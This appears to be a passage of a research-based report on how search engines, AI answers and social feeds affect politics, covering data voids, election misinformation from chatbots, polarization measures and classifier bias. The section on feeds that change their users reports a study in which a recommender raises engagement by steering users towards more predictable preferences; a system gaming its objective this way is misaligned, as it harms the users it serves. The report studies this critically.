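| Shown in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

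The 2020 difference in what Google showed was about as large as the difference between The Washington Post and The New York Times. Much of it disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, other personal characteristics and the words people searched for. Unreliable news sites were also rare, appearing on about 2% of results pages in 2018 and 0.7% in 2020. Strong Republicans visited more of these sites than other people, but Google did not show them more of these sites.

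So partisan reading came mostly from what users wanted. Limiting how one-sided each person's results may be would have changed little, and it would not control which results people follow. But the study doesn't rule out the kind of bias that Epstein fears at Google. If a search engine favoured one candidate for everybody, Republicans and Democrats would see the same slanted results, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the bias. Finding it requires comparing the results with an outside standard. The study also covered only computers and the first page of results, and it scored whole sites, so it would miss a bad article in a good newspaper.

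### When there is little good material to rank

A ranking can only be as good as the pages that match the query. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for searches that turn up few or no results. Golebiewski and boyd (2019), in *Data Voids*, describe how manipulators exploit them. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) lists the report's five types:

- Breaking news creates searches before reporters have published anything.
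- Manipulators invent a term, fill the web with pages that use it, and then get the media to repeat it.
- Reputable writers abandon an outdated term that people still search for.
- Different political camps use different words for one subject, so each finds only its own pages.
- Some disturbing queries keep returning bad pages because nobody has written better ones.

After a 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, a loose network of people tried to link the gunman to the left by posting about the attack on Twitter and Reddit before news reports appeared. They knew that search engines promote those sites when there is little else to show.

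Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015, blamed a search for his racism. He wrote that after reading about the killing of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager, he typed "black on White crime" into Google, and that the first site he found belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Nobody can check what Google showed him, because no public archive keeps old search rankings. WGBH's *What Happened When Dylann Roof Asked Google for Information About Race* (2017) reports that NPR tried the same search in late 2016 and early 2017. Several white supremacist sites were among the top results, though not the one Roof named. When the reporters had typed only "black on", Google's first suggestion was the whole phrase. Google replied that search reflects what is available on the web. Roof's account is poor evidence of what led him to kill, because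 his lawyer used it in his defence. NPR's test is better evidence that an ordinary search could lead straight to racist propaganda.

Google has marked some data voids with a notice that the results might be unreliable. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. The notice appeared for 0.021% of queries in October 2023 and 0.015% in March 2024. By September 2024, two months before the American presidential election, it no longer appeared, although the quality of the results had hardly changed. Using a model trained on Google's own notices, the researchers found 29 to 58 times as many low-quality pages of results as Google had marked.

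### Constraints that suit search, and their price

A source quality floor would keep sites below a set reliability score out of the results, or off the first page. How much the searcher loses depends on which pages remain. For "black on White crime", official crime statistics are reliable and close to the subject, so the searcher loses little. But one query in the study of Google's notices concerned a conspiracy theory about parasitic lizards, and reliable pages on that may not exist. If they don't, the search engine must show nothing, show pages on something else, or let the unreliable pages through. A floor also gets in the way of a journalist looking for an extremist site, and it may exclude a good new site that nobody has rated yet.

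A viewpoint rule would require more than one side near the top of the list. The cost in relevance can be estimated with a standard formula, which gives less weight to lower positions:

value of the list = sum over positions r of relevance ÷ log₂(r + 1)

Suppose four pages from side A have relevance scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The table shows how much value the first four results would lose under each rule, depending on how relevant side B's two best pages are.

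| Rule | Side B's pages score 0.6 and 0.5 | Side B's pages both score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One page from side B in the top three | 0.3% | 13% |
| The two sides alternate | 6% | 30% |

When both sides have good pages, putting one from each side in the top three barely lowers search quality. Alternating between the sides, which worked in the experiments, lowers it more. When one side has no relevant pages, either rule damages the results. A developer could therefore apply the rule only to debated questions and only to pages above a minimum relevance.

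The rule also needs labels for viewpoints, as in news feeds. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2020) found in simulations that several existing measures can detect a lack of diversity, but which one is most sensitive depends on the number of viewpoints and the kind of bias. On a factual question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, giving both answers equal prominence would mislead people.

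Special handling of election queries sacrifices little relevance. If someone asks how to register to vote, the election office's page is probably the most relevant result anyway, so it can go first. The risk is misclassifying the query. Someone who searches for "voter registration fraud" may want news reports or court rulings, and a registration form would be in the way.

Notices don't change the order of results, so they reduce relevance only by taking up space. The experiments with biased rankings suggest that notices help, but a search engine first has to detect the problem reliably. Google's notices often appeared and disappeared within hours, even when the results were very similar. None appeared on searches restricted to a single site, including sites with the lowest reliability scores, so a manipulator could avoid the notice by telling people to search that way. Labels on results may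 also affect what people read more than what they think. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) found that labels showing each result's stance made people's clicks more diverse, but found no convincing effect on their attitudes.

### One answer in place of a list

Search engines increasingly write answers themselves. Google's AI Overviews, for example, appear above the list of links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found them on 13.7% of searches overall but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. They were much rarer on politically sensitive subjects, which suggests that Google already restricts them there under an unpublished rule. Many people skip the search engine and ask a chatbot instead. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to McQue's NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

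A single answer leaves people less to choose from. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found that people tended to adopt both the position and the reasoning in the short extracts that search engines display above the results. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, the increase in votes was 48.7% when an answer box appeared above a biased list and 44.1% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who saw the box clicked on 21% fewer results, so they had less opportunity to find a different view.

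Accuracy is the more urgent problem in elections. Before the American midterms of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner) reports large differences between services and between English and Spanish answers. According to McQue, 13.9% of the answers to practical questions about voting in October were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a separate review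 of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found basic errors at rates of up to 48%.

The error rate depended more on the service than on the question, so developers can probably avoid many of these mistakes. A suitable constraint would be to show an answer about dates, places or eligibility only if it matches the election office's current page, and otherwise to give only the link. This is less convenient, but an extra click harms a voter less than a missed deadline.

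Tests of political balance also find problems. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. Developers have since replaced most of those models. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) examined which parties and politicians appeared in search results and AI answers before major elections, and compared their shares with an equal split and with outside benchmarks such as polls and election results.

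The choice of benchmark matters more in an answer than in a list, because an answer has less room. Suppose four parties poll at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a voter asks what they propose on housing. In a 200-word answer, equal treatment gives each party 50 words. Proportional treatment gives the largest party 80 words and the smallest 20, which may be too few to explain a policy, and it would give a party polling at 2% only four.

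An answer can give two sides equal space and still describe one side's policy in its supporters' terms and the other's in its critics' terms. A diversity rule for a single answer therefore has to cover both what the text claims and how it describes each position. One workable rule would have the system set out each main position in words its supporters would accept, link to a source for each, and separate disputed values from established facts. Developers could test the wording by showing it to supporters of each side, much as Community Notes asks raters with different views whether a note is helpful.

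A chatbot that recommends a candidate is no longer giving the voter a balanced set of arguments. When NPR pressed five chatbots, four produced lists of candidates to vote for. A developer could forbid such lists and have the chatbot offer to compare the candidates on issues the voter picks. The voter would have to read more, and could still steer the comparison by choosing the issues.

AI answers also make data voids harder to see. A list with two obscure websites at the top gives the reader some warning that little is known, but a language model can turn the same two pages into a fluent paragraph. For such questions, a constraint could require the system to state how few sources it found or to decline to summarise them.

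## Choosing what to measure, and how users and posters adapt to it

A political feed has no search query to check its results against. Most experiments on feeds have instead judged them by how warmly users feel towards the other party. This assumes that warmer feelings make a democracy healthier, and that the measure will stay accurate once a platform ranks by it, even though users and posters adapt to the ranking.

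### Whether warmer feelings protect democracy

People who detest their opponents may see an opposing victory as a threat, which gives them a reason to deny those opponents their rights or excuse rule-breaking by their own side. Surveys find that people who feel colder toward their opponents support democratic norms less, but something else, such as partisan media, could cause both. According to *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, some scholars expect this hostility to have dire consequences, while others doubt that it undermines democratic norms.

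In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) ran five experiments with 12,341 Americans that changed participants' feelings toward the other party and measured the effects. In four of them, participants played a trust game, in which one player receives money and can send some of it to a second player. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. The participant was always the second player. The first player appeared to support the other party and to have sent either a large share or nothing, mainly because of the participant's party.

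After three rounds of a trust game with a generous partner, people felt much warmer towards the other party and more comfortable with the idea of meeting its supporters. Their support for democratic norms, loyalty to their own party's representatives in Congress and estimates of unemployment did not change. The fifth experiment used other ways of warming people's feelings and also found no effect on support for democratic norms. Because the trust game mostly reduced hostility and the researchers measured the results immediately, the experiments don't show that years of growing hostility are harmless.

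A newer study suggests that warmer feelings towards political opponents increase support for democratic rights in some countries more than others. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes the study, in which Eelco Harteveld, Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues surveyed about 18,000 people in nine democracies. A third of the participants read that people on opposite political sides often have a lot in common, and then named three similarities between the group they liked most and the one they liked least. In six countries, this raised warmth towards the disliked group by 3 to 10 degrees. Support for basic democratic rights, including the disliked party's right to contest elections, also rose in Britain, Germany, Poland and Sweden, but mostly did not in the other two, Italy and the United States.

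The Americans in the study became warmer, but their views on democratic rights hardly moved, which fits the results of Broockman and colleagues. It does not fit well with what Berntzen told the University of Bergen, that American polarization may be too high for an experiment to reduce. In the other four countries, where the results were positive, warmth may not be what changed people's views, because naming similarities may have made them think about fairness directly.

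Developers therefore have some reason to treat warmth as a proxy for democratic attitudes in Sweden, but little reason to do so in the United States. The American feed experiments are consistent with this, since the feeds that changed warmth did not change support for undemocratic practices or political violence. Warmth may still be worth protecting, because people who dislike their opponents less are less inclined to avoid them or discriminate against them.

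### Conflict that a democracy needs

Some political theorists reject the aim of calming people down. Chantal Mouffe's theory of agonistic democracy holds that political groups often want incompatible things and that democratic institutions should let them contest these differences openly. Opponents should treat each other as adversaries with a right to compete, rather than as enemies to destroy. Citizens also need real alternatives, so a feed that hid sharp disagreement could weaken democracy.

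Protest movements like Martin Luther King's often have to offend people to get their attention. In 1966, while he was campaigning against housing segregation in Chicago, 63% of Americans told Gallup they had an unfavourable opinion of him. A ranking algorithm tuned to keep everyone's feelings warm could have moved his supporters' posts down.

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023), in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, reply much as Ovadya and Thorburn did for bridging, that the aim should be constructive conflict, not consensus. They distinguish disagreement about issues from hostility towards people. A post can, for example, condemn segregation, name the officials responsible and call for a boycott without denying anyone's humanity. They argue that suppressing all conflict would be "authoritarian pacification", and that platforms should not have the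 power to judge which movement is right. Platforms should instead reward constructive conflict more than destructive conflict.

This answers the objection in principle, but a feeling thermometer can't distinguish the two kinds of conflict, because a just protest and a smear campaign can both make people feel colder towards the other side. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri nonetheless consider affective polarization a reasonable place to start measuring. Asking whether the other party should be free to contest elections comes closer to Mouffe's idea of an adversary. Developers who want constructive conflict could ask users both how warmly they feel towards their opponents and whether those opponents should be allowed to campaign, protest and take office.

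### What happens when a measure becomes a target

Even a well-chosen measure can stop working once a platform ranks by it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose the hostile political posts in a feed are all open insults, and a classifier detects every one. When the platform starts ranking insults lower, some posters give up, while others switch to sarcasm, which the classifier misses.

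| Share of political posts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 10% | 4% |
| Hostile sarcasm | 0% | 4% |
| Hostility according to the classifier | 10% | 4% |
| Actual hostility | 10% | 8% |

Measured hostility has fallen by 60%, but actual hostility has fallen by only 20%. A platform with a 5% ceiling on hostile content would appear to meet it while 8% of the content it showed was hostile.

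The measure can also fail when nobody changes how they write. When the algorithm moves down the posts that the classifier identifies as hostile, the most engaging of the remaining posts take their places. If the classifier misses some hostile posts, some of those replacements will be hostile too.

Human ratings of a random sample of posts would reveal the gap. If raters agreed on what counts as hostile, a sample of 1,000 posts would put the true share of hostile posts at 8%, give or take 1.7 percentage points, clearly above the classifier's 4%. Engineers could then train the classifier to recognise sarcasm, which would help until posters found another way to evade it.

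A classifier that detects insults will miss some harmful posts. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri point out that appeals to fear often come before violence and can be more common than hate speech. A stream of accurate crime reports about one ethnic group may contain no insults, and people need crime news to stay safe. The researchers therefore favour changes that don't depend on judging posts. WhatsApp, for example, reduced the number of groups a user can forward a message to at once, and inflammatory rumours spread much less. Posters can't get round such a limit by changing their wording.

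### Feeds that change their users

People's opinions affect what they engage with, which affects what the system shows them next, and that may change their opinions. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, studies such feedback loops. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, use it to design a recommender that weighs engagement against polarization.

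For one user and one topic, let x be the user's opinion, with 0 as neutral and larger positive or negative numbers as more extreme. Let u be the slant of the recommended posts on the same scale, and x₀ the opinion that the user would hold without recommendations. The system tries to keep this cost as low as possible over time:

cost = −a·x·u + b·x² + c·(x − x₀)² + d·u²

The first term rewards engagement, which the model assumes is highest when strongly slanted posts match a strong opinion. The other terms penalise extreme opinions, movement away from the user's own beliefs, and heavy exposure to slanted posts. The full model covers many users and topics, and adds a penalty for showing connected users very different material.

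The penalties can outweigh the reward for engagement at every opinion only if

b + c > a² / 4d

Suppose that b, c and d are all 1 and that the user would naturally be neutral. With an engagement weight (a) of 2, the recommendation that minimizes the cost matches the user's opinion (x). The cost is then x², which is lowest when the user is neutral. With a weight of 4, the recommendation that minimizes the cost is twice as extreme as the user's opinion. The cost is then −2x², which falls as the user becomes more extreme, even though the formula still contains both penalties on opinion. To offset a doubling of the engagement weight, those two penalties must be four times as large.

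Users who hold firmly to their own beliefs may still keep such a system from making opinions too extreme. But Mariano and Frasca prove that when the system gives engagement too much weight, opinions can grow more extreme without limit, and in some cases no best recommendation exists. Their extended version, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), adds a penalty for recommendations far from the user's current opinion and finds similar failures.

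The model shows that a penalty can be too small to remove the incentive it was meant to counter, but a platform can't use the model to work out how large the penalty should be. Platforms don't observe opinions directly, and engagement doesn't always mean agreement, as replies on X show.

Feedback also affects the choice between a ceiling and a penalty. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) argue that a fairness rule applied at a single point in time may fail because the feedback loop keeps recreating the unfairness. They prefer a penalty that the system balances against engagement over a longer period.

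A system that plans ahead can also raise its score by changing what users want. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users who gradually adopt preferences their feed seems likely to satisfy. Users with certain preferences were more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by leading users towards them.

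The researchers scored the items that users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their preferences at the start, and the preferences they would have developed if the system had shown them random items. The penalised version weighted the three scores equally.

| What the system maximised | Score by current preferences (engagement) | Score by starting preferences | Score by preferences under random items |
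|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximised long-term engagement produced the most engaged users, but what they ended up choosing would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%, a loss Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. They chose a setting in which manipulating users increases engagement, so the results show that the incentive can exist, not that any real platform acts on it. De Pasquale and colleagues describe this kind of training as still largely experimental.

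*Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) suggests that platforms may need to include measures of polarization in the ranking objective. A system trained on such a measure could lower it in unintended ways. Suppose that 20 of 100 users have a gap of 80 degrees between their warmth towards the two parties, and the other 80 have a gap of 35. The average gap is 44. If the feed becomes so dull for the more polarized users that half of them leave, the average drops to 40, although nobody's feelings have changed. The system could also lower the gap by making people cooler towards their own party or less interested in politics.

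The penalty Carroll and colleagues use would discourage some of these changes, but it would also discourage good ones. A reader persuaded by a strong argument also moves away from their starting preferences, and deliberative democracy depends on people changing their minds this way.

### How the most active users shape everyone's ranking

A feed can become more extreme even if nobody's opinions change, because the most active users have the most influence on what is popular. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, using real people and rankings that changed as those people clicked.

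In a first experiment, 432 Americans saw articles in random order. They were about 9% more likely to click on an article than on the one just below it, and they preferred articles from their own political side. After reading an article, about half of those with strongly left-wing or right-wing views said they would like or share it, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

In the second experiment, 1,534 participants saw ten articles on each of four topics, such as immigration and vaccination. The articles on each topic covered the same event and came from outlets across the political spectrum. Each person clicked on one and said whether they would like or share it, which changed the order for the next person. The researchers ran 24 rankings, each with about 250 participants. Half of the rankings counted only clicks and showed everyone the same order. The other half kept separate orders for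 left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants, and gave an article 1 point for a click alone or 101 points for a click followed by a like or share.

When left-leaning and right-leaning people had separate rankings instead of a shared one, they clicked about 20% more often on articles from the far end of their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. Centrist articles fell from an average position of 2.4 in the shared ranking to 3.9 in the left's and 5.5 in the right's. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's *Ranking for engagement* describes a theoretical model in which rewarding likes and shares has a similar effect.

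The experiment changed both the reward for likes and shares and the splitting of people into groups, so it can't separate their effects. In the researchers' simulations, the split mattered more. The reward was also far larger than X's known weights, and the "extreme" category included left and right outlets as well as far-left and far-right ones. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on, not what they came to believe.

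In an ordinary trial, a platform changes the feeds of randomly chosen users, but clicks from both groups may still go into the same popularity counts. The change then affects the control group too, and the comparison understates its effect. D'Ignazi and colleagues avoided this by giving each version its own rankings and its own users.

### What posters learn

Posters also adapt to the ranking. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that posters learn from the ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for anyone to read.

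Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri collect evidence of how users and posters adapt to what platforms measure. In 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that his company's most divisive material was spreading furthest, which encouraged the company to produce more of it. He blamed a change that favoured comments and reshares. Former US senator Ben Sasse reported that celebrities who tried to stop stoking outrage started again when their numbers fell. When Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts, angry reactions fell by more than half and visits by only 0.18%.

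The evidence from publishers and celebrities is anecdotal, and they have a reason to blame the algorithm. The Facebook figures are stronger evidence about what ranking rewards, but they don't show that posters changed what they wrote.

If posters do adapt, trials on individual users will miss it. Suppose a politician's angry posts reach 100,000 people and their calm ones reach 60,000. A trial that halves the reach of angry posts among 1% of users lowers their total reach to 99,500, so the politician has no reason to change. If the platform halves their reach among all users, angry posts reach only 50,000 people and calm ones become the better choice.

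Experiments in which people leave social media have the same limitation, because participants still hear from politicians, journalists and friends who respond to its incentives. In South Sudan, peacebuilders found that hate speech from Facebook reached fighters who had no internet access.

The political scientist Kevin Munger believes that social media's largest effect by far is the audience's influence on the people who post. Clementson uses this argument to explain how ranking could do serious harm even though trials find mixed effects on individuals. This explanation is possible, but a small effect in a trial isn't evidence of a large one outside it, so researchers still need to measure what posters do.

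### Testing changes on simulated users

Outside researchers can't change a whole platform, so some build artificial ones. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on a real American survey respondent. The simulation ran for 10,000 steps, during which users posted about the news, reposted and followed each other. Half of the posts in each timeline came from accounts the user followed, and half were popular posts from other accounts.

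The users quickly sorted themselves by party, and only about 8% of follows crossed party lines. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and users with stronger partisan views were slightly more popular. The researchers then tried six changes, in stronger forms than a real platform would use.

| Change | What improved | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | Attention spread much more evenly | Strong partisans gained more influence |
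| Fewer widely reposted posts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly | Partisans kept their advantage |
| More posts from the other party | Almost nothing | Users still engaged mostly with their own side |
| More posts that show empathy or reasoning | Partisans lost much of their advantage, and about 13% of follows crossed party lines | Attention became more concentrated |
| Hidden repost and follower counts | Almost nothing | Users followed and reposted more |
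| Hidden profiles | Almost nothing | Party sorting continued |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the way networks grow through emotional sharing, not mainly in the algorithm. They write that the problems arose without recommendation algorithms, but half of each timeline in the basic version was popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. In the chronological version, which is a better test, users still sorted by party, but attention became much less concentrated, so the ranking caused much of that concentration.

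The gain in cross-party follows is also uncertain. One of the five runs of the basic version reached 13% without any change. A language model told to act as a Republican or a Democrat may behave more like a stereotype than a person would, which could exaggerate the sorting. The researchers warn of bias in the models and call their findings a starting point. They didn't test whether people would enjoy the altered platforms.

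*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) tested three ways of getting 13,835 simulated users to engage with verified news, using real posts from X. Moving news up the feed worked best. Adding news had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable human study, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This match supports using simulations to choose which designs to try first. But the study compared only one of the three methods with human results, and engagement with news is easier to simulate than a change in how people feel about their opponents.

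### What a developer could monitor

Since each measure can mislead in its own way, a developer needs several.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility according to a classifier | Changes in the feed within hours | Posters learn to get round it |
| Human ratings of randomly chosen posts | Hostility that the classifier misses | Raters may disagree or share a bias |
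| Warmth towards the other party | Changes in users' feelings | Norms may not change with feelings |
| Support for opponents' political rights | Changes in democratic norms | Effects may be too small to detect |
| Reach of an account's hostile posts compared with its other posts | What posters have a reason to write | Hostile posts may be about bigger news |

The last measure follows from a proposal by Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri that platforms monitor whether they reward divisive posts. In the politician's case, the ratio fell from 1.7 before the change to 0.8 after it. A platform could see that shift at once, long before posters adapted.

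Engineers should hold out at least one survey, using it neither to train nor to adjust the ranking. If the classifier detects less hostility but the held-out survey's results don't improve, the platform may be gaming its own measure. The survey should also continue to cover people who leave the platform, so that their departure isn't mistaken for an improvement.

To detect adaptation, a trial has to change the feeds of whole communities and run long enough for people to notice what works. This takes many more people than randomising individuals. A trial that randomises individuals needs about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD. If a platform randomised towns instead, and 1% of the variation in people's answers lay between towns, it would need about 190 towns in each group, with 1,000 answers from each town, to have the same chance.

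Even a trial of that size would mainly capture changes among local posters. National politicians have followers in every town, so changing the ranking in half of the towns would only partly change their incentives. A platform could instead introduce the new ranking one country at a time and compare how politicians' posts change there with how they change in countries that don't have it yet. With so few countries, an election or a scandal could easily distort the comparison, so the evidence would be weaker than a randomised trial's.

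## Whether a constraint can be even-handed between parties and groups

If a limit on hostile posts ranks more posts lower from one party than from another, the first party's supporters will call it biased. Whether they are right depends on what neutrality means. It can mean that a platform applies the same rule to every post, or that the rule has the same result for every party. When the parties' supporters behave differently, a platform can't achieve both.

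### The same rule or the same result

Suppose supporters of two parties write 10,000 posts each, and 6% of party A's posts and 2% of party B's score above a hostility threshold. A platform that demotes every post above the threshold demotes 600 posts from A and 200 from B. To demote 4% of each party's posts instead, the platform has to raise the threshold for A and lower it for B. It then spares 200 of A's posts that score above the original threshold and demotes 200 of B's that score below it. Two posts with the same score between the new thresholds are treated differently because their authors support different parties.

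Demoting an equal share of each party's posts also removes an incentive for its supporters to be less hostile. If the platform always demotes the most hostile 4% of each party's posts, a party whose supporters become twice as hostile has no more posts demoted than before.

But a rule that applies to every party can still affect one more than the others. Demoting every post about immigration, for instance, would mostly hurt the party that campaigns on immigration. The AAPA score has a milder form of this problem. One of its criteria is doubt that the other party's president won office lawfully. That criterion applied mainly to Republicans after the 2020 American election, and it might apply mainly to Democrats after a different one. A three-to-one result is therefore a good reason to check how the developer defined hostility, though it doesn't prove bias.

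### Unequal sanctions under a neutral policy

Twitter's suspensions after the 2020 election are the best-known example of this problem. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the election in October 2020, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

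The researchers then looked at the news these people had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Because liberal fact-checkers could produce a difference between the groups by themselves, the researchers also collected ratings from ordinary people, with both parties equally represented. Tech Policy Press' *Scientists respond to FTC inquiry into tech censorship* raises the same concern about bias. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The Trump group still shared far more of these links when only Republicans' ratings counted, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* A platform that suspended people for sharing such links would have suspended more Trump supporters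 even if it ignored party.

This doesn't establish that Twitter ignored party. As Reason points out, nobody outside the company knows why it suspended these users, and Trump's supporters had an unusual reason to share dubious claims in 2020, when he said the election had been stolen. But the researchers found a similar pattern in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023. The fourfold difference in links would account for the 4.4-fold difference in suspensions only if the risk of suspension rose in proportion to the number of bad links. Mosleh and his colleagues claim only that unequal suspensions aren't evidence of bias, and they accept that their analysis can't rule bias out.

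Rating whole sites is also crude, and most posts contain no link. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) avoided both problems by using Community Notes. They examined 218,382 notes that users proposed for English posts between January 2023 and June 2024. Republicans wrote 60% of the posts that attracted a proposed note and 70% of those with a note that raters found helpful, 2.3 times the Democrats' share. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample from the platform.

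If left-leaning raters had caused the difference, it should have narrowed under Community Notes, which requires approval from both sides, but it widened. Renault and colleagues conclude that the political makeup of the contributors can't explain the pattern. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because bridging can only select from the notes people write, and left-leaning contributors may have written more notes or better ones. The ratio also fell to 1.7 under one of the methods for inferring users' party. Neither study measured hostility, so neither shows which party a limit on hostile posts would affect more.

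### When most flagged posts are harmless

A classifier's mistakes complicate the comparison. Suppose that 2% of a million posts are hostile, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It correctly flags 18,000 posts and wrongly flags 49,000. Of the 67,000 flagged posts, 73% are harmless, although the classifier is right about 95% of all posts. In general, if h is the share of posts that are hostile, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, then

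share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − h) ÷ [f(1 − h) + c × h]

Reducing f matters most when hostile posts are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless posts, 35% of its flags would be wrong. A stricter threshold would achieve that 1% rate, but it would also miss more hostile posts. Checking the 67,000 posts again with an independent classifier that had the same error rates would leave 13% of the remaining flags wrong. In practice that share would be higher, because different classifiers often make errors on the same phrases.

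The same classifier would affect the two parties as follows, with 10,000 posts from each.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | 600 | 200 |
| Hostile posts flagged | 540 | 180 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 470 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 47% | 73% |

If a classifier flags posts for a trait that is more common in party A's posts than in party B's, its error rates can be identical for both parties while a flag on one of party B's posts is far more likely to be wrong. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that when a trait is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect classifier can't have the same error rates for both groups and also make its flags equally reliable for both. Party B's supporters could therefore complain that flags on their posts are less reliable, while party A's could complain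 that more of their posts are flagged.

The mistakes also mean that flag counts understate how much the parties differ. Party A wrote three times as many hostile posts but received only 1.5 times as many flags.

### Who bears the errors

Real classifiers make mistakes at different rates for different groups. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. Part of the problem came from the people who label such data. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect.

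Reclaimed slurs cause similar mistakes. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Rebecca Dorn and colleagues tested five language models on harmless uses of anti-LGBTQ slurs. The models did worst on posts whose authors appeared to belong to the group the slur targets.

People who describe abuse may have to repeat the words used against them. Cinoo Lee and colleagues studied posts from a neighbourhood network in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans and machines* (2024). Five moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described racism they had experienced. Human users did the same, so a platform can't solve the problem by relying on user reports instead.

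A constraint can also be uneven between languages. At Meta's request, the consultancy BSR reviewed the company's conduct during the fighting between Israel and Palestinian groups in May 2021. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more posts per user in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. This led to the difference in wrongful removals and left more hostile Hebrew posts up.

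An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. If a group writes 5% of the harmless posts, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of those but only 5% of everyone else's, the overall rate is 5.25%. A developer has to measure errors separately for each dialect and language, using raters who know it. These errors can also put one party at a disadvantage. Most Black Americans vote Democratic, so a classifier that misreads African-American English will wrongly demote more Democrats.

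### Language models as raters

Language models can judge context better than older classifiers, but their instructions can bias them. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) describes tests in which models took on left-wing or right-wing personas and labelled hate speech against political groups. The small model Llama-3.1-8B flagged more posts with left-wing personas than with right-wing ones, whichever side the posts attacked. Personas made two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, more sensitive to hate speech against the persona's own side.

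These results show how far a prompt can move a model's judgements, but not which way a model leans without a persona. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) tested for such a lean by putting different politicians' names into the same sentences and having models rate the sentiment towards each person. The ratings changed with the name, and tended to favour politicians on the left and disfavour those on the far right. However, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that models disagreed with different demographic groups of human raters to a similar extent. The choice of model, the prompt and how much people disagreed about a post all mattered more than the raters' demographics.

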